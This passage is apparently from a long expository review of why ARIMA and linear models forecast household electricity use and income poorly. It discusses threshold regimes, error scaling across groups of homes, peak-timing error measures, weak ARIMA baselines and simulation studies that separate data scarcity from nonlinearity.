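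Right-skewed use violates the assumption of normal errors. *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting of Residential Loads* (2025) estimates a separate distribution for each half-hour of the day from Australian data. One of the distributions it shows has a long upper tail, and another has two peaks. An ARIMA model forecasts the mean, but if the logarithm of daily use is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 60% of days fall below the mean. The usual symmetric interval also has too low an upper limit. *Forecasting Electricity Smart Meter Data Using Conditional Kernel Density Estimation* (2014) recommends forecasting the whole distribution for this reason.

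A level shift, such as a lodger moving in or the purchase of an electric car, violates stationarity. If average use in the example home rises permanently from 20 to 28 kWh, the old AR(1) model forecasts 24 kWh on a typical day and stays 4 kWh too low until someone re-estimates it. Re-estimating on a record that spans the shift overstates the autocorrelation. Suppose daily use is pure noise with a standard deviation of 5 kWh, around 20 kWh in the first half of a long record and 28 kWh in the second. The estimated lag-1 autocorrelation is about 0.39, even though yesterday's deviation from the current level does not help forecast today's. An ARIMA(0, 1, 1) model with a smoothing share of 0.2 adapts without re-estimation and is only 1.7 kWh too low on average after a week. However, it also adapts to the low use during a holiday, so its forecasts are too low when the family returns.

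The assumption of constant variance fails within a single day. Suppose a home's half-hourly errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 kWh at night and 0.5 kWh in the evening, with equal numbers of each. The pooled standard deviation is 0.36 kWh, so the 95% interval is ±0.70 kWh. This interval covers practically every night reading but only about 84% of evening readings, and the evening is when a network operator most needs to know the upper limit.

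People cook and shower at irregular times. If a peak of 2 kWh comes at 6 p.m. or 7 p.m. with equal probability, the forecast with the lowest MSFE is 1 kWh for both hours, so the forecast peak is half the height of the real one. Repeating yesterday's pattern gives a peak of the right height but doubles the MSFE, because a mistimed peak causes errors in both hours. At 6 p.m., a forecaster could do better by checking whether the peak has come, because if it has not, it must come at 7. High use at that hour should lower the next forecast, but at most other hours it should raise it. A standard ARIMA model cannot do both, because it uses the same weights for every hour.

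### A household with two regimes

Absences and returns suggest a model with two sets of coefficients. *A Bayesian Perspective on Residential Demand Response Using Smart Meter Data* (2016) describes hourly use with hidden "high" and "low" states, which may indicate whether anyone is at home. The states tend to persist, since people rarely come and go every hour. A threshold autoregressive model is simpler, because yesterday's use determines which regime applies today. Howell Tong developed this type of model in 1978, according to *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field. *State-Dependent Autoregressive Models* (2020) gives the two-regime form, which looks like this for an invented household:

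At home, if y(t−1) > 14: y(t) = 16 + 0.2 y(t−1) + e(t)

Away, if y(t−1) ≤ 14: y(t) = 6.4 + 0.2 y(t−1) + e(t)

In this example, a household uses an average of about 20 kWh a day in the at-home regime and about 8 kWh in the away regime, when only the fridge, the freezer and some background heating are running. The error has a standard deviation of 3 kWh. About once every six weeks, a day's use crosses 14 kWh, for instance because everyone leaves at noon, and the household changes regime. Each regime is linear, but a process with two different regimes is nonlinear as a whole (*Nonlinear Causality in Time Series Networks*, 2024).

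If we fit a single AR(1) model to a record long enough to make estimation error negligible, the weight on yesterday's use is about 0.84. This is much higher than the 0.2 within each regime because most of the correlation between days comes from staying in the same regime. Average use is 14 kWh, so the forecast is 14 + 0.84 × (yesterday's use − 14).

| Yesterday's use (kWh) | Regime today | Threshold forecast | Single AR(1) forecast |
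|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Away | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| 13 | Away | 9.0 | 13.2 |
| 15 | At home | 19.0 | 14.8 |
| 20 | At home | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| 26 | At home | 21.2 | 24.1 |

After a quiet day at home with 15 kWh, the AR(1) model forecasts 14.8 kWh, which is typical of neither regime. Only about 9% of days fall between 12 and 16 kWh. After a busy day with 26 kWh, the model carries over too much of the excess, so its forecast is too high. It does reasonably well after days near either regime's average, because the fitted line passes close to both averages.

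Longer horizons make the problem worse. Seven days after an away day of 8 kWh, the AR(1) forecast has risen to 12.2 kWh, while the best forecast is about 9.5 kWh because the household is probably still away. Even the correct model eventually forecasts 14 kWh, because the current regime doesn't help predict which regime will apply in three months. At that horizon, a forecast between the two regimes' typical values minimises the MSFE, and the forecaster can only improve on it by reporting two likely values instead of one.

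The next-day MSFE is 9.0 for the threshold model and about 13.4 for the single AR(1), which is 49% higher. Adding a second lag to the AR model reduces this to about 12.4. By comparison, estimating one useless lag from 20 observations raises the MSFE by less than 5%, so the wrong form can increase forecast error far more than scarce data. The difference depends on the gap between the regimes. If their averages were 12 and 16 kWh instead of 8 and 20, the AR(1) model's MSFE would be only about 10% higher than the threshold model's.

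About 60% of 20-day records of this household contain only one regime, so a forecaster could not use them to estimate the other. An AR(1) model fitted to such a record would have nearly the right form and would forecast well until the household left or came back.

### Household income

Evidence of nonlinearity is unusually detailed for household income. Economists have long used a linear model that splits the logarithm of income into a persistent part η and a temporary part ε:

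y(t) = η(t) + ε(t), with η(t) = η(t−1) + v(t)

The persistent part is a random walk, so each shock v(t) adds to everything that came before. If the temporary part is independent from one period to the next, observed income follows an ARIMA(0, 1, 1) model. In this model, a pay rise ten years ago still counts in full, whether the household has since had a promotion or a redundancy.

Arellano, Blundell and Bonhomme (2017), in *Earnings and Consumption Dynamics*, removed this restriction by replacing the random walk with a general function:

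η(t) = Q(η(t−1), u(t))

Here u(t) is the rank of the new shock, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a given past income, Q(η, 0.1) is the level that the persistent part falls below with 10% probability. Persistence is the slope of Q with respect to past income. It measures how much of a past income difference between two households remains after both receive a shock of the same rank. In the random walk, persistence is always 1.

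The data come from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), a long-running American household survey. Arellano, Blundell and Bonhomme (2016), the working-paper version, describes a sample of 792 households, each with a married, working male head aged 25 to 60 and six readings between 1999 and 2009. Earnings are before tax and adjusted for differences in education, family size and similar characteristics. The persistent part is hidden, so the estimation alternates between simulating it for each household and fitting regressions for 11 points of the distribution. Six readings are far too few to estimate Q for one household, so the model is pooled, with all households sharing the same function.

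Arellano and colleagues found that persistence depends on the size and sign of the new shock. The persistence of measured earnings was about 0.9 to 1 when a high-earning household had a good shock or a low-earning household had a bad one. It fell to as little as 0.3 to 0.4 when a high earner had a bad shock or a low earner had a good one. If the past earnings of two high-earning households differed by 10%, the gap two years later would be 9% or 10% after good shocks to both, but only 3% or 4% after very bad ones. A job loss or career change can wipe out much of the effect of a good earnings history. Norwegian register data show a similar pattern, so survey errors are unlikely to explain the American result. Persistence was nearly constant in earnings simulated from the linear model, which Arellano and colleagues had estimated on the PSID.

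Arellano, Blundell and Bonhomme (2015), an earlier draft, compares simulated earnings after a shock at the 10th percentile with earnings after a median shock. The 10th-percentile shock left earnings 7% lower for households with low persistent income and 19% lower for those with high persistent income. The linear model would forecast the same percentage reduction for both groups.

Other estimates agree more on the direction of the effect than on its size. Without the temporary part, Arellano and colleagues put the lowest persistence at 0.6 to 0.8. *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Earnings Dynamics using a Hidden Markov Model* (2023), which also uses the PSID, reports values above 1.5 for some combinations of income and shock and negative values for others. The coefficients may also change with the economy. *Nonlinear Micro Income Processes with Macro Shocks* (Almuzara, Blundell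 and colleagues, 2026) uses PSID data from 1970 to 2019 and finds that recessions raise persistence for low-income households and lower it for high-income ones.

These results are less damaging to a point forecast than they first appear, because the slope of the mean forecast is persistence averaged over all possible shocks. For a high earner, persistence is low after bad shocks and high after good ones, and for a low earner it is the reverse, so the two averages can be almost the same. Balke, Bonhomme and Lamadon (2026) tested this more directly in *Indirect Variational Inference*, using yearly data on 741 PSID households from 1980 to 1989. They estimated separate curves for the mean and the spread of next year's persistent income. The mean was close to a straight line with a slope of about 1, while the spread was U-shaped, widest for households with very low or very high incomes.

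That U shape is enough to produce uneven persistence. In their model,

persistence = slope of the mean + (slope of the spread) × z

where z is the size of the shock in standard deviations. If the mean has a slope of 1 and the spread narrows by 0.3 for each unit of income, as it might for a poor household, persistence is 1 after a median shock but about 0.6 after a shock at the 90th percentile (z = 1.28). A linear model would therefore forecast the household's average income well and misjudge the risk around it.

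The distribution of the shocks adds to that misjudgement. *Recovering Latent Variables by Matching* (2019) finds that both permanent and temporary shocks to household labour income in the PSID are far from normally distributed. Guvenen, Karahan and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Data on Millions of U.S. Workers Reveal About Lifecycle Earnings*, found the same for individual American men. Most of their earnings changes were small and a few were enormous (very high kurtosis), and the distribution had a longer tail of losses than of gains. Forecast intervals that assume normal shocks are therefore wider than necessary in ordinary years but still too narrow to cover a disastrous one.

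### What an ARIMA user can repair

ARIMA users have standard remedies for several of these mismatches. For skewed data, they can model a transformed series. The Box–Cox family of transforms is

w(t) = [y(t)^λ − 1]/λ

with the logarithm as the limit when λ approaches 0. A λ of 0.5, in effect a square root, also works for days with zero use. For the earlier forecast of 8 kWh, whose interval began below zero, a log transform with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale gives an interval from 3.0 to 21.3 kWh. Converting the forecast back gives the median, and the forecaster must multiply it by about 1.13 in this case to get the mean. Neither transform turns a distribution with two well-separated peaks into one with a single peak.

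Regressors let a model include causes from outside the series. The forecaster models electricity use as the sum of known influences, such as holidays and temperature, and a remainder that follows an ARIMA model. The SARIMAX study from 2012 takes this approach for customers whose use is clearly seasonal and sensitive to temperature. *A Single Scalable LSTM Model for Short-Term Forecasting of Disaggregated Electricity Loads* (2019) finds that the relationship between household use and weather is nonlinear, but a linear model can include a regressor that is a nonlinear function of temperature. For example, the number of degrees below 16 °C is zero on all warm days and rises as the weather gets colder. With a coefficient of 1.5 kWh per degree, a day at 6 °C adds 15 kWh, while days at 20 °C and 25 °C add nothing. The improvement from a temperature regressor depends on having a good weather forecast.

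Outlier terms account for exceptional days in the past. One reading of 178 kWh, the highest in Erbil, would raise the next AR(1) forecast for the 20 kWh home to 99 kWh. A term that equals 1 on that day and 0 on all others removes this effect, and a term that changes permanently from 0 to 1 accounts for a level shift. These terms only help once the forecaster knows what happened, and on the first day of low use the forecaster can't tell whether the household is on holiday or has moved out.

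Bootstrap intervals replace the normal distribution with the model's own past errors. A computer draws errors at random, adds them to the forecasts, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. If the past errors are skewed, the interval is too. Drawing only from errors at the same time of day also accounts for variance that differs by time of day. However, with 20 past errors, the ends of a 95% interval depend almost entirely on the largest and smallest errors.

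| Mismatch | Useful remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Right-skewed use | Log or Box–Cox transform, bootstrap intervals | Distributions with two peaks |
| Variance that depends on the time of day | Bootstrap by time of day | Too few errors per time slot in short records |
| Level shifts | Level-shift term, differencing | Slow recognition of a new shift |
| Absences | Outlier terms, calendar regressors for holidays | Unannounced departures and returns |
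| Appliances that switch on and off | Temperature regressors for heating and cooling | Run times of other appliances |
| Irregularly timed peaks | None of these | Peaks that are too low and too broad |

The last three rows give the strongest reason to use a different kind of model, such as a threshold model or a nonparametric one like kernel regression, nearest neighbours or regression trees. Each added term or regressor also needs its own coefficient, and a short record may not contain enough data to estimate it.

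### When a linear forecast is good enough

A nonlinear process doesn't always need a nonlinear forecast. Consider a heater that uses 2 kWh an hour when on and nothing when off. If it is on, it stays on for the next hour with a probability of 70%, and if it is off, it comes on with a probability of 10%, regardless of how long it has been in either state. The expected use in the next hour is 1.4 kWh after an hour on and 0.2 kWh after an hour off. An AR(1) model gives exactly these values:

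y(t) = 0.2 + 0.6 y(t−1) + e(t)

When past use can take only two values, a straight line can always pass through the expected outcome for each. No other model based on past use has a lower MSFE, even though the line forecasts 0.2 or 1.4 kWh, amounts the heater never uses in an hour. The linear form fails for the machine that always stops after two hours, because whether it keeps running depends on how long it has already run.

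More flexible models also improve forecasts little when a household's behaviour hardly varies. *Household Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2014) compared ARIMA, exponential smoothing and neural networks, and concluded that advanced methods add little in homes where demand stays constant for many hours of the day, unless the forecaster adapts their use to each household.

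## Third explanation: there is little to predict, and ARIMA loses less than reported

Flexible models also gain little in a home whose electricity use varies a lot without any pattern. If most of the variation is unpredictable, every model has a large error and the differences between models are small. ARIMA's defenders can add that many published comparisons exaggerate these differences, because the error measure favours the wrong forecasts or because the researchers set up the ARIMA model badly.

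### Error that no model can remove

The MSFE of any forecast that uses past readings is the sum of two parts:

MSFE = σ² + average of (best possible forecast − forecast used)²

The best possible forecast is the true average of the next value, given the past. Even a forecaster who knew this average would face the first part of the error, σ², which is irreducible. The second part is reducible and includes estimation error and misspecification. The first two explanations concern the causes of this reducible part, and according to the third, it is small.

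Suppose an ARIMA model has an MSFE of 25 for a home's daily use, and 90% of that is irreducible. The best possible model would have an MSFE of 22.5. The typical error, the square root of the MSFE, would fall only from 5 to 4.74 kWh, or about 5%. A more realistic model that removed half of the reducible part would lower the typical error by 2.5%.

The irreducible share of forecast error varies widely. An AR(1) model of the right form, fitted to 20 readings, has an MSFE of about 1.10σ², so 91% of its error is irreducible. For the household with an at-home and an away regime, 67% of a single AR(1) model's error is irreducible, so a perfect model would reduce the MSFE by a third.

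σ² also depends on what the forecaster knows, so an error is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. For example, a forecaster could predict a family's departure on holiday from the family's calendar, but not from the meter readings.

A comparison with a naive rule can make a model look more skilful than it is. In Erbil, where ARIMA came close to newer models, Neupane found that the best methods cut the error of the seasonal-naive forecast by 20 to 25%. If a home's use were normally distributed noise around a fixed level, forecasting the average every day would cut the seasonal-naive forecast's mean absolute error by 29%, because the seasonal-naive forecast would have twice the MSFE. A cut of 20 to 25% is therefore possible without predicting any day-to-day changes.

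### Why one home is harder to forecast than a hundred

When a forecaster adds homes together, many of the errors in their individual forecasts cancel, because one family cooks late on an evening when another cooks early. For example, 100 homes might each use 20 kWh a day, with a forecast error standard deviation of 5 kWh, or 25%. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation for the total is 5 × √100 = 50 kWh, which is 2.5% of the 2,000 kWh the homes use together.

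Some errors do not cancel, because a cold evening raises demand in every home at once. Sevlian and Rajagopal (2014), in *A Scaling Law for Short Term Load Forecasting*, measured both effects with a year of hourly data from more than 180,000 Californian customers. They formed random groups of 1 to 100,000 homes, forecast each group's total a day ahead, and fitted the curve

relative error (%) = √(3562/W + 41.9)

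where W is the group's average hourly use in kWh and the relative error is the typical error divided by W. The first term shrinks as the group grows. The second covers errors that adding homes cannot cancel. An average home used 1.05 kWh an hour, which gives these values:

| Homes in the group | Relative error, one day ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 100 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 6.7% |
| 100,000 | 6.5% |

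*Short Term Load Forecasts of Low Voltage Demand* (2018) examines 88 real feeders, the cables that supply a street or small neighbourhood, and finds that percentage error falls as demand rises, in proportion to demand to the power −0.47. This is close to the −0.5 expected if customers were independent and identical. *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (Haben, Arora and colleagues, 2021) reports that demand curves are fairly smooth for groups of more than about 100 households and become increasingly spiky below that.

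Sevlian and Rajagopal also compared models at one hour ahead, and the results are their best evidence in ARIMA's defence. For a load of 1 kWh, about one home, the fitted error was 54% for each of three seasonal AR models, 53% for support vector regression (a nonlinear method) and 56% for a neural network. Location mattered much more than the model. With the same AR model, the error was about 62% for homes near the coast and 46% for homes inland. The models differed clearly only for very large groups, where their errors levelled off at between 1.2% and 2.1%. Sevlian and Rajagopal concluded that most methods applied to small groups merely fit random noise, a conclusion they called somewhat controversial.

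That conclusion may be too strong. The five models relied on past consumption, so they could all have missed the same predictable behaviour. The comparison also used a year of hourly readings per home, so it doesn't show how ARIMA performs on short records. It does make it unlikely that linearity alone greatly reduces the accuracy of forecasts one hour ahead.

### The double penalty

Irregular timing causes a further problem when researchers score forecasts. As the earlier case of a peak at 6 or 7 p.m. showed, a mistimed peak causes errors in two hours, an effect known as the double penalty. In the following example, a household's use peaks at 6 p.m. (all hourly values in kWh):

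| | 4 p.m. | 5 p.m. | 6 p.m. | 7 p.m. | 8 p.m. | MSFE | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual use | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Forecast with a late peak | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Flat forecast at the average | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Forecast with no peak | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Only the forecast with the late peak shows that demand will be high, yet it scores worst on both measures. Haben's *Why developing household level energy forecasts is difficult* gives the example of a home battery. If the forecast has a peak at roughly the right time, a controller can charge the battery beforehand, which it can't plan to do from a flat forecast.

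Haben, Ward and colleagues (2014), in *A new error measure for forecasts*, proposed a measure that tolerates small errors in timing. It reorders the forecast values to match the outcome as closely as possible, moving each value by at most w time steps:

adjusted error = minimum over permitted reorderings f* of [Σ |f*(t) − y(t)|ᵖ]^(1/p)

With w = 0 this is an ordinary error measure. Haben and colleagues set p to 4, which gives missed peaks more weight than squaring does. In the example, allowing a shift of one hour reduces the late-peak forecast's error from 2.38 to 0, while the flat forecast's error stays at 1.61 because reordering equal values changes nothing. Haben and colleagues also report how far the values had to move, to distinguish a late peak from one that is on time.

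Haben and colleagues tested the measure on ten weeks of half-hourly readings from each of 600 British homes, forecasting the last week one day at a time. One forecast repeated the same day of the previous week, and another averaged past weeks after aligning their peaks. On the ordinary measure, a flat forecast did at least as well as repeating last week in 495 homes, and at least as well as the aligned average in 240. When they allowed shifts of up to 90 minutes, these numbers fell to 225 and 32.

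The adjusted measure is also biased, since it can lower the error of a forecast with peaks but never that of a flat one. In two of the three homes that Haben and colleagues examined closely, the reordering moved values about as far as random shifts would have, so it was probably matching noise in the forecast to noise in the data.

The double penalty can make ARIMA look better than it is. Without seasonal terms, an ARIMA forecast for tomorrow evening is nearly flat, so ordinary error measures favour it over a forecast with realistic peaks. Even when the two nearly tie in MSFE, the ARIMA forecast may be less useful to anyone who needs to anticipate peaks.

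### Scores that follow the use of the forecast

A network operator mainly wants to know when a cable will be overloaded. Kaas, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models*, built a score around this question and applied it to 200 German feeders, which supply 36 homes each on average. A fuse melts after a sustained overload, so they counted a peak whenever average demand over an hour exceeded 40% of the feeder's maximum. Precision is the share of forecast peaks that occurred, and recall is the share of actual peaks that the model forecast. The score combines them:

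F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Kaas and colleagues did not test ARIMA, but their simplest method is in effect a seasonal AR model. It averages the same weekday over the last four weeks, so its four weights are fixed at 0.25. They compared it mainly with foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on very many time series. The table shows results for forecasts up to four days ahead, with F1 scores for peaks in consumption. The upper forecast is a level that demand should exceed only 5% of the time. For the four-week average, it is the highest of the four past values.

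| Method | Mean absolute error (kW) | F1, central forecast | F1, upper forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-week average | 5.32 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Chronos-Bolt, with weather | 4.11 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Chronos-2, with weather | 3.84 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Chronos-2, without weather | 4.81 | 0.72 | 0.55 |

Among the nine methods, the four-week average ranks seventh on mean absolute error, fifth on F1 with the central forecast and second on F1 with the upper forecast. A foundation model scores best on each measure, but the gap is considerably smaller when forecasts are scored on the task they are used for. The four-week average does much worse at predicting when solar panels will feed power back into the grid, with an F1 of 0.41 against 0.78 for Chronos-2, because it does not account for the weather.

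Most of Chronos-2's advantage in ordinary accuracy also comes from weather data. With weather data, its mean absolute error is 28% lower than that of the four-week average, but without them it is only 9% lower. The 28% is optimistic because the weather data came from forecasts made one to three hours ahead, which an operator would not have four days in advance. An ARIMA model with weather regressors might close part of the gap, but Kaas and colleagues did not test one.

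*Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (Chattopadhyay, Oelhaf and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference at peaks. On 485 British feeders, averaging the last seven days at the same time of day gave a slightly lower overall error than Chronos-2 (0.091 against 0.094, as a share of recent peak demand). At times of high demand, the average's error was 0.199 and Chronos-2's was 0.138. Part of this advantage arises because the study deliberately used a Chronos-2 forecast that demand should exceed only 30% of the time, and did not raise the seven-day average in a similar way.

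### Weak ARIMA baselines

A baseline is the simple method that researchers use to judge a new one. Four shortcuts can make ARIMA an unfairly weak baseline:

- **No daily or weekly terms.** In hourly data, an AR(1) model with a weight of 0.6 carries over less than 5% of a deviation after six hours, so it cannot forecast tomorrow's evening peak.
- **One fixed order for all homes.** A low fixed order can suit short records, as the forecasting competitions showed. But if the order leaves out an important cycle or differences the data too often, the forecasts suffer in every home.
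- **A single test period.** The result may depend on whether the family happened to be on holiday.
- **No updating.** A model that forecasts several months from one starting point cannot use yesterday's reading, which its competitors may receive.

The first of these affects a comparison on 709 Irish households. In *Short term load forecasting based on ARIMA and ANN approaches*, Tarmanini, Sarma and colleagues (2023) used 12,865 hours of readings and concluded that a neural network forecasts better than ARIMA. Their ARIMA model has no seasonal terms, even though the data are hourly. They chose its order from a single table of 144 combinations and did not explain which households the table covers. The network had 709 inputs, apparently one per household, so it may have learned from other homes while ARIMA could not. They also describe the data split unclearly, as 90% of the data for testing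 and 10% of the tested data for training.

Most importantly, the table of errors covers only one household, customer 221. The mean absolute percentage error was 174% for the network and 689% for ARIMA, although the text also gives figures of 1.80% and 2.61% without explaining the discrepancy. By this measure, both models did worse than a forecast of zero for every hour, which would have an error of 100%. Percentage errors are very large when use is low. For example, a forecast of 0.8 kWh for an hour with 0.1 kWh is 700% too high. An ARIMA model without a daily cycle forecasts too high in this way every night. The comparison shows that a badly specified ARIMA model can fail, but not how ARIMA compares with neural networks across 709 homes.

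A more recent comparison uses data with a daily cycle but has other problems. Manoj (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Load Forecasting for a Single Household*, trained models on the first 80% of one British home's hourly data and tested them on the rest. The typical error was 2,816 watts for seasonal ARIMA, 623 for repeating the previous day and 453 for XGBoost, a method that combines many regression trees. Manoj fixed the ARIMA order without a search and included no weekly seasonal term, although the home used almost no electricity at weekends. Manoj also gave XGBoost the previous hour's use as an input and used the test data to decide when to stop training it.

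ARIMA's mean absolute error in this test was 2,565 watts, close to its typical error, so the forecasts were far off most of the time and not just at peaks. One possible cause is that the model differenced the data twice, once by hour and once by day, and then extended a slight trend. Over a test period of about 3,000 hours, a false trend of less than 2 watts per hour would produce an average error this large. ARIMA lost to a rule that is a special case of seasonal ARIMA, so the result is stronger evidence of a problem with the set-up than of a weakness in linear models.

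*Household Electricity Demand Forecasting* offers early evidence that elaborate methods in general forecast single homes poorly. The ARIMA models came from auto.arima, and the benchmark was persistence, which repeats the last value. The models were trained on only three to seven days of data and forecast from 15 minutes to 24 hours ahead. Across 16,038 forecasts for one German and one American home, the elaborate methods rarely beat persistence. But in the American home, where use fluctuated more, exponential smoothing and the neural network beat persistence on half-hourly and hourly data. ARIMA also improved there with more days of training, which fits the first explanation.

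Measuring error as a percentage favoured persistence in the German home. About 70% of its readings were between 25 and 30 watts, but occasional peaks raised the weekday average to 44. A model that forecast this average, as ARIMA is designed to do, would be about 60% too high for most of the day. The study is weak evidence about ARIMA in particular because it covered only two homes and used a percentage measure. However, the neural network had similar difficulties, which suggests that ARIMA's linear form was not the main problem.

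### Small gains over many homes

A small average gain over ARIMA can still matter to a company that forecasts for thousands of homes. When each home has its own battery or tariff, the savings add up, and a pooled model does not need separate tuning for each home. The gain may also be large in some homes even when the average is small. If one home in five behaved like the household with two regimes and the rest offered no gain, a perfect model would reduce the MSFE by 33% in those homes but by only about 7% on average.

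Small errors matter more for the total when all homes share them. In the earlier example of 100 homes with an MSFE of 25 each, suppose that 22.5 is irreducible and independent between homes, while 2.5 comes from a mistake that the ARIMA models make in all homes at once, such as underestimating demand in a cold spell. For the total, the independent parts add up to 100 × 22.5 = 2,250, but the shared part grows with the square of the number of homes, to 100² × 2.5 = 25,000. Correcting the shared mistake would reduce the typical error for each home by only 5%, but would reduce the typical error for the total from 165 to 47 kWh. A forecaster who needs only the total could avoid much of this problem by fitting an ARIMA model directly to the total.

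## Is the loss due to scarce data or to the linear form?

When AR models fitted to each household separately forecast poorly, fitting a single AR model to many similar households can help show why. If the cause is scarce data, the pooled model should forecast clearly better. If the cause is the linear form, pooling should change little, and only a nonlinear model should help. If there is little to predict, neither pooling nor a nonlinear model should help much.

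Household data alone can't show whether the loss comes from scarce data or the linear form, for the same reason that the competition series couldn't. In a simulation, however, the researcher knows whether a linear model is correct.

### Five simulated processes

Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020), in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, generated series from two linear and three nonlinear processes:

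| Process | How the next value arises | Observations per short series | Steps forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(3) | Weighted sum of the last three values, plus a random error | 18 | 3 |
| Seasonal AR | Constant plus 0.85 times the value 12 steps back, plus a random error | 24 | 3 |
| Threshold | One of two AR(2) equations, depending on whether an earlier value was above 2 | 60 | 12 |
| Chaotic logistic map | 3.6 y(t−1) [1 − y(t−1)] plus a random error, but never below 0 | 60 | 12 |
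| Mackey–Glass | 90% of the last value, plus an amount that first rises and then falls with a much earlier value | 60 | 12 |

The logistic map describes the growth of animal populations. On average, a value of 0.2 is followed by 0.58, a value of 0.5 by 0.90 and a value of 0.9 by 0.32, so no straight line fits the relationship. The Mackey–Glass equation describes fluctuations in white blood cells. It has no random error, so a perfect model could forecast it almost exactly.

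In the main experiments, the 100 series in each group came from one process with the same coefficients, so pooling them did not mix different kinds of behaviour. These short series were consecutive pieces of one long series, and Hewamalage and colleagues also fitted models to the long series as a whole. A local model then had 1,800 observations of the AR(3) process instead of 18 from which to forecast the same values. The researchers repeated each experiment on 1,000 simulated data sets, or 100 for the threshold and Mackey–Glass processes.

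The comparison included local AR models, a pooled AR model and three nonlinear pooled models. One of the nonlinear models was a recurrent neural network, which processes a series in order and carries forward information from earlier values. The others were a simpler neural network and boosted regression trees. The errors below are symmetric percentage errors, which divide each absolute error by the average of the forecast and the outcome.

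### When the linear form is correct

For the AR(3) process with 18 observations per series, the pooled AR(3) model had an error of 17.71%, the local AR(3) model 19.53% and the local AR(10) model 32.92%. All three models can represent the true process, since an AR(10) model becomes an AR(3) model if its last seven weights are zero. Scarce data alone can therefore make a model with the correct form forecast worse than another model.

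The long unbroken series shows how much of each local model's error comes from the short record. The last column uses the earlier formula for estimation error, with the square root of 1 + (p + 1)/T to convert from MSFE to typical error.

| Local model | Error with 1,800 observations | Error with 18 observations | Rise | Rise expected from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(2) | 17.48% | 18.79% | 7% | 8% |
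| AR(3) | 17.47% | 19.53% | 12% | 11% |
| AR(10) | 17.55% | 32.92% | 88% | 27% |

The formula works well for the two small models, even though it describes forecasts one step ahead and the simulation averages over three steps. It fails for the AR(10) model because it leaves out terms in 1/T², which are large when 11 coefficients are estimated from 18 values. With only 18 observations, the AR(2) model forecasts better than the AR(3) model, even though the AR(2) model leaves out a lag that belongs in the equation.

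Pooling removes nearly all of this loss. The pooled AR(3) model's error is 17.71%, only slightly above the 17.47% of a local model with 1,800 observations. With only a few series in the pool, the local AR(2) model was the most accurate, but the pooled AR(3) model overtook it as more series were added.

The recurrent network also beat the local AR(3) model, with an error of 18.12%, although the data had no nonlinear pattern. Its error was higher than the pooled AR model's. A household study in which a pooled neural network beats local ARIMA models therefore does not show that household behaviour is nonlinear. The study would also need to compare the network with a pooled linear model.

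A local model can do well on a very short record if it has few coefficients and the right ones. For the seasonal process, a local model with a single seasonal weight had an error of 4.90% with 24 observations, against 4.93% for a pooled AR(12) model and 4.86% for the best network. Two other local models failed for different reasons:

- The local AR(12) model includes the seasonal lag but has 12 weights to estimate. Its error was 7.69% with 24 observations and 4.77% with 2,400, so it lacked data.
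- The local AR(3) model leaves out the seasonal lag. Its error was 8.88% with 24 observations and 8.86% with 2,400, so it had the wrong form.

The true process is linear, so nonlinearity does not explain the AR(3) model's failure. The model resembles the hourly ARIMA models without daily terms that some household studies use as baselines. A forecaster who knows the cycle's length can correct this mistake without data from other households.

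### Splitting the loss for nonlinear processes

When the true process is nonlinear, a local AR model loses accuracy both because data are scarce and because its linear form is wrong. The difference in error between the local and pooled AR models measures the loss from scarce data, because both models are linear. The difference in error between the pooled AR model and the pooled recurrent network measures the loss from the linear form. Hewamalage and colleagues did not divide the loss this way, but the last two columns are differences between their published errors. The AR models have 15 lags.

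| Process | Observations per series | Local AR | Pooled AR | Pooled network | Loss from scarce data | Loss from linear form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 60 | 23.89 | 21.21 | 20.57 | 2.68 | 0.64 |
| Threshold | 240 | 25.10 | 24.50 | 23.68 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Chaotic logistic map | 60 | 57.67 | 53.37 | 49.21 | 4.30 | 4.16 |
| Chaotic logistic map | 600 | 52.65 | 52.46 | 48.12 | 0.19 | 4.34 |
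| Mackey–Glass | 60 | 9.22 | 7.13 | 1.47 | 2.09 | 5.66 |
| Mackey–Glass | 240 | 7.99 | 7.77 | 1.20 | 0.22 | 6.57 |

With 60 observations, scarce data accounts for 81% of the loss in the threshold series, 51% in the chaotic series and 27% in the Mackey–Glass series. Scarce data and the linear form therefore both contribute to the loss, and their shares depend on how nonlinear the process is.

With 600 observations instead of 60, the loss from scarce data in the chaotic series almost disappears, while the loss from the linear form stays about the same. *Clustered Local Projections for Short and Ultra-Short Time Series* (2026) found a similar effect of length in a different task, estimating how a series responds to a shock. Pooling reduced the estimation error by 80 to 90% for series of 25 to 60 observations, but typically added some error for series of 500.

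If the gap between the local and pooled AR models comes from scarce data, a local AR model fitted to an unbroken series of 6,000 observations should do about as well as the pooled one. It does, with errors of 21.19% and 21.21% respectively for the threshold process, 52.91% and 53.37% for the logistic map, and 6.81% and 7.13% for Mackey–Glass.

Hewamalage and colleagues also fitted a threshold model to the threshold process, which allows a check on the loss from the linear form. With 6,000 observations, this model's error was 20.52%, or 0.67 points below the AR model's, a difference close to the 0.64 in the table. With 60 observations, however, the local threshold model, fitted to one series, had an error of 22.26%. This was worse than the 21.21% of the AR model pooled across 100 series, even though the AR equation is the wrong one for this process.

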